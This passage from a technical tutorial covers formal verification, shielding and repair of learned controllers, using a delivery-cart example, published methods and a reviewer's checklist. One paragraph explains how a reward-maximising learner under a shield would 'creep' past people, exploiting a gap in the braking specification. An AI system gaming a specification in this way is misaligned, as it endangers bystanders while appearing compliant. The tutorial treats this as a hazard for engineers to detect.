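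On Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land upright in wind, bounds alone settled all the checks for the first two steps in about a tenth of a second each. They settled one of three at step 3 and none from step 4 onwards. The exact solver then took over, and needed about 35 seconds for step 4 and between 400 and 550 seconds for step 10. Using the bounds to simplify the solver's task made it about four times as fast at step 10 as the exact method in Hosseini and Lomuscio's *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2023). That paper also introduced what they describe as the first algorithm for checking such agents without a time limit.

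Marzari and colleagues point out that approximations usually include hidden states that no history of inputs can produce. A checker may then report a violation that never occurs, and nobody has an efficient test for telling such states from reachable ones.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, cause two further problems. They use softmax and multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so the piecewise-linear encoding for ReLU networks cannot represent them exactly. They also read a history of varying length directly instead of summarising it in a hidden state of fixed size. The only entry for transformers in Marzari and colleagues' table of methods covers single decisions, and they rate it as not ready for reinforcement learning policies.

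With several learned controllers, the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. To avoid searching all of them, one can check each agent separately and count the team as safe if no agent makes an unsafe decision. This works for requirements such as "no cart drives at a person", but it can miss failures caused by how agents interact. For example, two carts that always give way could wait for each other forever at a doorway. Marzari and colleagues consider it an open question when separate checks are sufficient.

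Hosseini and colleagues checked teams of two and four recurrent agents that have to spread out over a set of landmarks. Their requirements concerned only the first agent's position. One was that the agent stays at a landmark for t steps in a row, starting within the first t steps. They tried values of t up to 9, so the requirements reached up to 18 steps ahead, and the checking time grew almost exponentially with t. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues use a bounded form of alternating-time temporal logic, which is used to state what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. In their systems, neural networks handle perception and conventional program logic picks the actions.

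Methods that cover several steps are hard to compare. Marzari and colleagues report that these methods have no standard benchmarks, unlike those for single decisions, which are compared in an annual competition. Akintunde and colleagues knew of no other tool that accepted their CTL requirements. Hosseini and colleagues compared their tool with two earlier methods, and Lomuscio is an author of both.

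## Repairing or restricting a controller that fails

After a failed check, an engineer can change the policy, or keep it and block its unsafe actions at run time. Neither helps if no policy can meet the requirement. For a finite MDP, Storm can check this first by computing the best probability that any policy can achieve, as it did for Frozen Lake.

### What the checker returns

If a requirement forbids an order of actions, a single run shows the violation. For the controller "always drive", this run is drive, see, drive. The engineer reads the run backwards to find the last decision where the controller had an alternative. Here that decision is the final drive, because the cart could have braked. If every alternative at that point also leads to a violation, as when a car is already going too fast to stop, the engineer has to look further back.

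When a controller fails a liveness requirement, it can repeat a loop forever without meeting the requirement, and a repair has to change a decision on that loop. Sometimes the loop shows that the requirement is too strong. The "brake for people" controller can loop forever without arriving, and braking is the only decision on that loop with an alternative. Changing it would violate the safety requirement, so it is better to weaken the requirement that every run contains an arrival.

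Showing that a controller exceeds a probability bound can take several runs. Suppose the cart that drives on towards a person one time in ten must have a probability of contact of at most 0.21%. The run drive, see, drive, hit has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%, which is within the bound. The run in which the cart brakes for the first person and hits the second adds 0.018%, and the total of 0.218% exceeds the bound. To guide a repair, one can add up the probability of the failing runs that pass through each decision. Here, all of them pass through driving on in "person ahead". In a larger model, these totals show where a change could help most, although the new action may also cause failures.

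Showing that some branching formulas fail takes a whole tree of runs. Under "always drive", the cart can no longer arrive after the run drive, see, drive, hit. To prove this, the checker has to show that no continuation from "contact" includes an arrival. That involves only one state with an idle loop here, but could involve thousands of states in a larger model. A repair can keep the controller out of these states or change an action in one of them so that some continuation leads out. The cart can only idle in "contact", so the repair has to keep it from getting there.

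### Retraining on counterexamples

Counterexamples can serve as training data. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) describes the usual loop, which searches for counterexamples, adjusts the policy to remove them, and searches again. If a verifier does the searching and the loop ends, the policy is safe. But the loop may never end, because each adjustment can create new counterexamples. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) examines when such loops end, using a verifier that returns the worst violation each time.

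*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) fine-tunes a learned controller using data from a safety controller that overrides the learned controller's unsafe actions. Each override becomes an example of what the learned controller should have done in that state. If the safety controller no longer intervenes after fine-tuning, one can be fairly confident that the learned controller is safe, but this is not a proof.

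Retraining adjusts weights that influence the network's actions in many states, so fixing one decision can spoil others that were right.

### How a shield works

A shield leaves the policy's weights alone and replaces unsafe actions before the controller carries them out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought this idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on reactive systems, which respond continually to their inputs. A shield for a finite model takes five steps to build and use:

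1. Translate the safety requirement into a monitor, a small automaton that follows the run and records a violation.
2. Combine the model with the monitor, so that each state becomes a pair of a model state and a monitor state.
3. Delete every pair in which the monitor has recorded a violation. Then delete every pair in which each available action might lead to a deleted pair, and repeat until nothing changes.
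4. In each remaining pair, allow only the actions whose possible outcomes all remain.
5. While the controller runs, let allowed actions through and replace all others with allowed ones.

The three-state automaton described earlier for the cart's requirement can serve as the monitor. Combined with the cart's model, it gives eight reachable pairs.

| Cart's state | Monitor | What can happen next | Result |
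|---|---|---|---|
| clear | nothing pending | drive, to "moving" | kept |
| moving | nothing pending | chance, to "delivered" or "person ahead" | kept |
| person ahead | sighting pending | brake, to "waiting", or drive, to a violation | kept, but only "brake" is allowed |
| waiting | nothing pending | pass, to "clear" | kept |
| delivered | nothing pending | idle | kept |
| passing, delivered or contact | violation | any | deleted |

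The shield therefore turns "always drive" into "brake for people". With the reward used earlier, the expected return from "person ahead" falls from 0.72 to about 0.70, while the probability of eventually delivering from there rises from 0.8 to 1.

The repetition in step 3 lets the shield forbid actions that could lead to danger later. Suppose the cart could also rush in "clear", and would then be going too fast to brake if it saw someone. Step 3 first deletes the state in which the cart sees a person while moving at high speed, because the only action there is to drive on. It then deletes the state in which the cart is rushing, because chance may lead from it to the deleted state. The shield therefore forbids rushing in "clear", before anyone is in sight.

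Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example with a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 the tank could reach 100 before the valve can close.

The deletions are computed by solving a game in which the environment is the opponent. The game uses no probabilities, and the model of the environment can be coarse, but it must include everything the environment may do. If it does, the shield prevents every violation. The shield also interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if the environment in the model could then force a violation.

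### Training with a shield

During training, a shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions or correct the action it chooses. Correction also works for a policy that has finished training. If the shield corrects an action during training, the designer can penalise the learner for its original choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. In both cases, the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The sepsis network was an exception because the check covered the network without its training shield.

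Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. Each shield for the grids, the car and the tank took at most two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. On the water tank, shielded and unshielded learners both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it sooner. In Seaquest, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented violations without changing the score.

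The details of the correction affected the reward. On a 15 × 9 grid, the learner found the best route only when it was not penalized for corrections and ranked three actions by preference, from which the shield picked the first safe one. It settled on a worse route when it proposed a single action or was penalized.

### Shields for probability bounds and nested requirements

Deleting actions is too crude for a probability bound, because the risk that a controller may take in one state depends on the risk it takes elsewhere. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in *SC2*, present a shield for a fragment of PCTL called continuing PCTL, or CPCTL:

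φ, ψ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ ψ | P≥b[φ Wc ψ]

Here p is a fact, "true" or "false". A run satisfies φ Wc ψ if φ holds forever, or up to and including a moment when ψ holds. If ψ is "false", this is G φ. The fragment has no "or", allows negation only on facts, and cannot require that something eventually happens. It can express the cart's braking requirement as P≥1[G ¬violation] if the monitor's state is part of the model.

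Nested formulas can limit how often a controller gets into dangerous situations, even if most of them end without harm. "Always drive" satisfies P≥0.95[G ¬contact], because it hits someone in only 2% of runs. But it violates P≥0.95[G P≥0.9[G ¬contact]], because in 10% of runs it meets a person and then has only an 80% chance of avoiding contact.

The method adds a target to each state, which is the probability of satisfying the property that the controller still has to achieve from there. Suppose the cart must satisfy P≥0.99[G ¬contact], so it starts with a target of 0.99:

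- From "moving", the cart arrives with probability 0.9 and meets a person with probability 0.1. If "delivered" gets a target of 1, "person ahead" needs only 0.9, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.
- In "person ahead", driving on avoids contact with probability 0.8, while braking can achieve 1. Driving on half the time gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9, which just meets the target.
- If the cart brakes, its target is 1 from then on, so it has to brake for everyone it meets later.

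The cart then hits someone in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1% of runs, exactly the permitted share. A simpler scheme in the tutorial by Goodall and colleagues carries the unused risk forward and blocks any action whose risk exceeds it. Under that scheme, the cart would arrive at "person ahead" with an allowance of 1%, so it could never drive on, because doing so has a 20% risk.

In SC2, the learner chooses its action probabilities and the targets for the next states. The shield accepts the choice if the weighted average of the new targets is high enough and some policy can achieve them all. Otherwise, it mixes the choice with a safe one. A nested formula needs a target for each probability operator, and the program computes which combinations of targets are achievable before training starts.

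Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy used during or after training satisfies the formula, and that the best shielded policy earns as much reward as any policy that satisfies it. But training may not find this policy. The program also needs the complete MDP, including its probabilities. The printed definition of the sets of targets that the shield may use reverses an inclusion, so it would accept targets that no policy can achieve.

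The experiments use the requirement P≥q[G P≥0.6[G ¬unsafe]], with q set to 0.5 or 0.9. With probability at least q, the agent must always keep at least a 60% chance of never reaching an unsafe state. Below 60%, a designer might want a person to take over. "Safe during training" therefore still allows up to 10% of runs to reach an unsafe state when q = 0.9, and up to 40% when q = 0.5. The second limit is 40% rather than 50% because the starting state itself must offer a 60% chance of staying safe.

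They trained policies for a streaming buffer, a 15 × 15 grid with bombs, and two Pac-Man mazes. The larger maze has over 100,000 states even after they left out the coins, which don't affect safety. They conclude that the method does not sacrifice optimal reward, but they show only learning curves for the two values of q. Without an unshielded learner for comparison, the curves do not show how much the requirement reduces the reward.

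### Repairing individual cells

A shield has to run alongside the controller, whereas ReachECO, a procedure by Kresse and colleagues, builds the corrections into the controller itself. It applies to controllers that divide the continuous states into finitely many cells and take one action per cell, as Trainify's networks do. In their experiments, the controllers are Boolean circuits trained by gradient descent.

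ReachECO bounds the reachable states step by step until it finds a box of states that might lead to an unsafe state. It then searches for a different action after which the controller can continue safely up to the step where the violation appeared. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches for a safe continuation that is one step longer. Each cell has only one action, so repairs for different boxes can conflict. A solver searches for a choice of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original policy. The check then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect.

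The repair is a small additional circuit that recognises the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the controller's output. Outside those cells, the output stays exactly the same.

Kresse and colleagues prove that every repaired controller has the kind of safety certificate described earlier, either for a fixed number of steps or without a time limit. They also prove that the procedure always ends, though possibly without a repair. If it tries every action and the solver has enough time, it finds a repair whenever the bounds allow one. Trying every action usually takes too long, so the experiments tried only some.

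| System | Controllers | Changes | Time for check and repair | Certified result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 5 | 12.6% of behaviour on average | 19 seconds on average | no collision, without time limit |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | safe until docked |
| Car avoiding two obstacles | 1 | 39 cells | 42 seconds | passes the check |

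In cruise control, the repair raised the mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861, so it did not reduce performance. Before repair, the docking controller that needed 3,309 changes was safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs from the region checked. The changes covered less than 0.001% of its cells, and its reward rose slightly.

The car had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs before the repair. The repair changed some cells that the simulated car almost never entered. These cells may correspond to rare failures or to states that only the loose bounds include, and Kresse and colleagues cannot tell which. The repair may therefore have changed some behaviour that was already safe.

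ReachECO was also compared with retraining on cruise control. When the methods were given the states from which a collision was unavoidable, ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed 8.2% of the controller's behaviour. Fine-tuning the same kind of controller on counterexamples took 25 seconds and changed 96.9%, and fine-tuning an ordinary ReLU network took about half an hour and changed 47.8%. Both kinds of fine-tuned controller passed the check. Without this information, fine-tuning with the STLGym tool produced no controller that was safe in all simulated runs, and some of the fine-tuned controllers lost much of their reward.

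This knowledge matters because searching many steps ahead is slow. On a smaller set of starting distances, ReachECO took 163 seconds on average without it, 3 seconds with it, and 29 seconds when learning the losing states during the search. All three systems have few dimensions, and Kresse and colleagues say their main remaining challenge is handling larger systems.

### Writing weights with feedback from a model checker

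In Gross's work, language models wrote networks in up to three steps. The language model first used the PRISM model and the requirement to write all the weights. It then edited them to match a list of optimal actions that Storm had computed. Finally, Storm computed the probability that the network satisfied the requirement, and the language model edited the weights again if that probability was too low.

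A language model can write such weights because a few neurons can encode a simple rule. For a whole-number fuel level, relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4) is 1 if the level is at least 4, and 0 otherwise. Further neurons can combine such conditions. Most of the errors were clerical. Of DeepSeek's 67 answers, 32 had the wrong shape, usually because a table of weights had a few rows too many or too few. Of Kimi's 28 answers, 8 had the wrong shape. The program detected these errors before Storm checked the networks.

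The 18 runs described earlier say nothing about how well repair works, because every network reached the best possible probability before the language model saw any optimal actions or feedback. The evidence on repair comes from six further runs, in which the taxi also had to avoid carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel:

P≥1[¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2]

All six runs ended with a network that satisfies this requirement, and in five of them the network satisfied it from the start. In the sixth, editing the network to match the optimal actions repaired it.

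The same kind of editing broke one of the five good networks, raising its share of optimal decisions to 98.4% but lowering its probability of meeting the requirement to 0. Storm's feedback included this probability, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, but didn't mark which decisions were at fault. After one more edit, the probability was 1 again. This is the only one of the 24 runs in which checker feedback repaired a network, so it shows that such a repair is possible but not how often it works.

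The model for this requirement has 6,880 states, so an error rate of 1.6% means at most about 110 wrong decisions. However, a single wrong decision on the taxi's route can violate the requirement.

A controller may choose an optimal action in every state and still not achieve the best probability. Gross counts an action as optimal if the controller can still achieve that probability by acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the cart could also wait in "person ahead" and remain in that state. Waiting would count as optimal, since the cart could still brake later and deliver with certainty. But a policy that always waits there would never deliver after meeting a person, so it would deliver only 90% of parcels despite a perfect score. For a pure safety requirement that must hold with certainty, choosing an optimal action in every state is enough, which is why a shield can use a list of those actions.

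### Choosing a route

| Route | What it needs | Retraining | Run-time component | Reported effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| retraining on counterexamples | a verifier and a model of the surroundings | yes | none | varies, with large losses in some cruise control runs |
| shield for a safety requirement | a model of everything that can happen | optional | shield | best shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones |
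| shield for nested probabilities | the full MDP with its probabilities | yes | record of the current targets | no comparison without the shield |
| repair of individual cells | equations of motion and a controller with cells | no | none, apart from the built-in patch | higher reward in cruise control, little change in docking |
| weight edits by a language model | a finite MDP and a small network | no | none | best possible probability, on small models |

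Trainify's splitting of boxes after a failed check belongs with retraining, since the network has to learn again with the finer boxes.

If a policy takes a lot of compute to retrain and its network is too large to analyse, a shield is often the most practical choice, because it needs only the policy's proposed actions. But a shield that uses the same camera as the cart misses the same people, and a repair built into the controller has the same weakness. Retraining or editing the weights adds no run-time component, but the engineer has to check the whole policy again after each change.

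A shielded controller also needs to be checked against the requirements that the shield does not enforce. If the cart could wait in "person ahead", its shield would allow both braking and waiting. Always replacing "drive" with "wait" would prevent every violation of the braking requirement but leave the cart standing in front of the first person it met. Checking whether the cart can still arrive would reveal the problem, and replacing "drive" with "brake" instead would solve it.

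## Judging a claim that a controller has been verified

A controller can be dangerous even if its policy satisfies the formula it was checked against. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi (2003) give two main reasons to distrust a passed check: the model may contain errors, and the specification may be incomplete. A failed check usually comes with a counterexample, which someone will investigate. Most tools return nothing further after a passed check, so an error that makes a formula pass can go unnoticed for a long time.

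### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

The cart's requirement, AG [see] ¬E[true {¬brake} U {drive} true], restricts only what happens after a see-transition. If the modeller omits that transition, or labels it "saw" in the model and "see" in the formula, every policy satisfies the requirement, including "always drive".

Such a formula passes vacuously. *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, by Purandare and Somenzi, defines this to mean that the formula holds and some part of it could be replaced with anything without changing the result. A checker only has to try the replacement that makes the formula hardest to satisfy, which is "false" for a part under an even number of negations and "true" for a part under an odd number. If the formula still holds, it holds with any other replacement too.

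For the cart, replacing everything after [see] with "false" gives AG [see] false, which means the cart never sees anyone. If this formula also holds, the rest of the requirement had no effect on the result. A reviewer can run the same test by checking whether EF ⟨see⟩ true holds.

In 1997, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues at IBM developed an efficient vacuity check for a part of universal CTL. In their experience, about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment. Their method replaces only one part of each formula. Kupferman and Vardi later extended vacuity checks to CTL* and to every part of a formula.

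Purandare and Somenzi tried the more thorough kind of check on 588 CTL formulas for 88 models, including circuits, protocols and puzzles. Of the 470 formulas that held, 100 held vacuously, across 35 models. The method by Beer and colleagues found only 34 vacuous formulas, in 8 models. In most cases, the thorough check took about as long as ordinary model checking.

The narrower method found nothing wrong in one of the models, a floating-point multiplier. For one of its formulas, however, 20 of 24 replacements passed. Purandare and Somenzi looked into these passes and found that the model never set one of the multiplier's inputs and that an overflow could corrupt the exponent of the result.

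Contradictory assumptions also make a requirement vacuous. *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the documentation for Certora's commercial verification tool, gives an example of a rule for a program that holds people's money. The rule assumes a deposit followed by a transfer, and concludes that the recipient has a positive balance. But the deposit succeeds only if its call includes a payment, the transfer fails if its call includes one, and the rule uses the same payment value for both. No run reaches the conclusion, so any other conclusion would have passed too.

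Missing brackets can have a similar effect. Manganaris and colleagues describe an agent in an office building that must never enter the conference room while it is busy. In the notation used here, they write this requirement as G busy → ¬conference. By the usual convention, G applies only to "busy", so the formula means that if the room is always busy, the agent is not in it at the start. An agent that starts in another room satisfies this even if it later enters the conference room during a meeting. The intended formula is G(busy → ¬conference).

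To rule out vacuity, one must show that the requirement applies in at least one run, and a box model can't prove that such a run exists. For example, the speed requirement that Jin and colleagues verified for mountain car applies only near position 0.2, so a single simulated run that passes this position is enough to show that the requirement applies to the real car.

Some vacuous passes are harmless. The requirement that the cart do nothing but idle after a hit, AG [hit] AG [¬idle] false, passes vacuously for "brake for people" because this policy never hits anyone. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that users do not consider every detected vacuity a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check.

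Still, the check of "brake for people" gives no evidence that the cart would stop after a hit. To test whether the formula could detect a faulty shutdown, one can add a hit to the model and let the cart drive on afterwards. The formula should then fail. This test is based on coverage. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* explains that a part of a model is covered if changing it could make the verification fail.

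### Pairing safety with progress

A cart that never moves satisfies the braking requirement. The usual remedy is to add a progress requirement, such as P≥1[F delivered], and check it on the same policy and model. Otherwise, both requirements may pass even though no single network is both safe and useful.

A single until formula can express both requirements, like the one that requires the taxi to finish both jobs without carrying a passenger on low fuel. Gross also checked that requirement on the six networks that language models had written for the jobs alone. All six finish both jobs, so checking only progress would have missed that two of them satisfy the combined requirement with probability 0.

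A progress requirement should normally include a deadline. A cart that moves only once in a million steps still eventually delivers its parcel with probability 1. The "Brake for people" policy delivers within two steps with probability 0.9 and within six steps with probability 0.99, so it satisfies P≥0.95[F≤6 delivered], while the very slow policy does not.

### Labels that miss the hazard

Suppose the cart's designers add an action called "creep" to the state "person ahead". It moves the cart forward slowly and, like "drive", leads to "passing", with the same 0.2 chance of a hit. A policy that drives in "clear" and creeps in "person ahead" satisfies the braking requirement, because no step named "drive" comes between a sighting and a brake. But it hits someone in 2% of runs, as often as "always drive".

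Training can steer a policy towards such a gap. A shield built from the braking requirement would block "drive" after a sighting but allow "creep". Under the reward used earlier, creeping past a person earns as much as driving on and slightly more than braking, so a learner that maximises this reward perfectly with the shield in place will creep.

The test with EF ⟨see⟩ true does not reveal the problem, since the creeping cart does see people. Dong, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2002), in *Vacuity Checking in the Modal Mu-Calculus*, extended vacuity checks to the action names in a formula. When they applied their checker to published case studies, they found vacuous formulas that nobody had noticed. For the cart, one can replace ¬brake with "true":

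AG [see] ¬E[true {true} U {drive} true]

This means the cart never drives again after a sighting. "Brake for people" violates it, because the cart drives on once the person has passed. The creeping cart satisfies it, so the original result did not depend on braking. A reviewer should then ask whether the cart ever brakes.

One can also check for the harm itself. The requirement P≤0.01[F contact] fails for the creeping cart, whatever the action is called. Another option is to list what the cart may do instead of what it may not do:

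AG [see] [¬brake] false

This formula allows only a brake as the next visible action after a sighting, so it would also fail if the cart sounded a horn before braking. That failure may be a false alarm, but it means someone has to decide whether the new action is safe, whereas the original formula accepts any action that isn't named "drive".

Facts about states can be wrong as well, especially if they depend on a threshold. Suppose "near" is true when the distance sensor reads less than 2 metres, but the sensor sits 0.4 metres behind the front bumper. A person 1.9 metres from the bumper is then 2.3 metres from the sensor and does not count as near. AG(near → ¬drive) can therefore hold for a cart that drives towards this person. Repeating the check with a threshold of 2.5 metres may reveal such errors. It also helps to have someone label a sample of states by hand, mostly close to the threshold,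 and compare their labels with the program's.

The word "see" is ambiguous. If it means that the camera has detected a person, a cart with a covered lens never sees anyone, so it satisfies the braking requirement. If the requirement is meant to protect people whether or not the camera detects them, the model needs one event for a person's presence and another for the camera's detection.

### Models that differ from the world

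The 2% risk of contact under "always drive" is based on a 0.1 chance of meeting a person on each attempt. In a busier building where that chance is 0.2, the risk doubles to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%. The requirement P≤0.03[F contact] would hold in the model but fail in that building.

Other results change by different amounts.

| Policy and event | Chance of meeting a person: 0.1 | Chance of meeting a person: 0.2 |
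|---|---|---|
| "always drive": contact | 2% | 4% |
| drives on one time in ten: contact | 0.22% | 0.49% |
| "brake for people": contact | 0 | 0 |
| "brake for people", but the camera misses one person in 20: contact | 0.11% | 0.25% |
| "brake for people": delivery within six steps | 99% | 96% |

The zeros hold however often the cart meets people, but only if the model includes every step that can occur. The fourth row adds one missing possibility, an undetected person, and the risk is no longer zero. That row also assumes that the camera misses each person independently, but in fog it might miss everyone.

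Probabilities estimated from data are uncertain. If the cart met a person on 5 of 50 recorded attempts, the estimate is 0.1, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.22. The probability of contact under "always drive" could then be from about 0.7% to 4.4%. The modeller should repeat the check with both ends of the interval, or report the value at which the verdict changes. For P≤0.03[F contact], that value is 0.15. A step that never occurs in the data needs similar care. If the brakes worked in all 300 tests, they could still fail about 1% of the time.

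According to Marzari and colleagues, most verification methods assume that the environment's dynamics are known or accurately approximated, but real systems face disturbances and changing conditions. They consider it an open question whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to the policy together with one environment, or to a set of possible environments. A verification report should at least make clear which of these it covers.

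They also point out that many safety-critical failures come from improbable events over long periods. A 0.11% risk of contact per delivery may sound acceptable, but it gives about a 67% probability of at least one contact over 1,000 independent deliveries. The cart's model ends after one delivery, so its results have to be converted before they are compared with a yearly limit.

Time steps that are too long can hide a hazard. If a model records the cart's position every 2 seconds and the cart moves at 1.5 metres per second, it could be 1.5 metres in front of a person in one state and 1.5 metres past them in the next. "The cart is never within a metre of a person" would then hold in the model, even though the cart drove through the spot where the person stood. One can test for this by halving the time step and repeating the check. The sepsis model has the same weakness, but its four-hour windows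 come from how its data were prepared, so shortening them would require building a new model.

### Conventions in the tool

The checker and the deployed controller may also choose different actions from the same network output. Suppose the cart can also turn, but only in "clear", and its network gives "turn" the highest score in "person ahead". COOL-MC replaces an unavailable action with the alphabetically first available one, so it chooses "brake" and the braking requirement holds. If the modeller renames "brake" to "stop", COOL-MC chooses "drive" and the same network fails the requirement.

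The software on the real cart may follow another rule, such as choosing the available action with the next-highest score, or ignoring the invalid command and continuing with the previous action, "drive". A reviewer should ask for a list of the reachable states in which the network prefers an unavailable action. Gross's program already collects these states, because it shows them to the language model when a network fails its check. If there are none, the substitution rule makes no difference. Otherwise, the deployed controller has to use the rule used in the check, or someone has to repeat the check with the controller's rule. In Gross's experiments, the language models had access to COOL-MC's rule when they wrote the weights, so their networks may rely on it.

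The numerical tolerance can matter too. With the margin of 0.0001 that Gross allows for numerical error, a network could pass a requirement of probability 1 while failing once in 10,000 runs, or about once a day in a fleet that completes 10,000 runs daily. On a finite chain, the checker can avoid this problem for requirements of probability 1 by searching the chain's transitions instead of solving equations.

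### A reviewer's checklist

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Does the deployed controller choose its actions exactly as the checked policy did? | It draws actions at random, or replaces unavailable actions by a different rule. |
| Has someone other than the author put the formula into words? | The author is the only person who has read it. |
| Does the situation that triggers the requirement occur in the model? | Nobody checked, or no run contains it. |
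| Does the formula fail when someone plants the fault it should detect? | It still holds. |
| Which progress requirement does the same policy satisfy, and within what time? | There is none, or it was checked on another network. |
| Which actions can cause the harm, and does the formula cover all of them? | The list of actions has changed since someone wrote the formula. |
| Do the labels agree with human judgement near the thresholds? | Nobody compared them. |
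| Where do the probabilities come from, and at what values would the verdict change? | The report gives only single estimates. |
| What does the model assume about sensors, brakes and the time between decisions? | Sensors and brakes always work, and nothing happens between steps. |
| How many steps or runs does the result cover, and did the check finish? | It covers one short run of a machine that will operate for years, or the checker ran out of time. |
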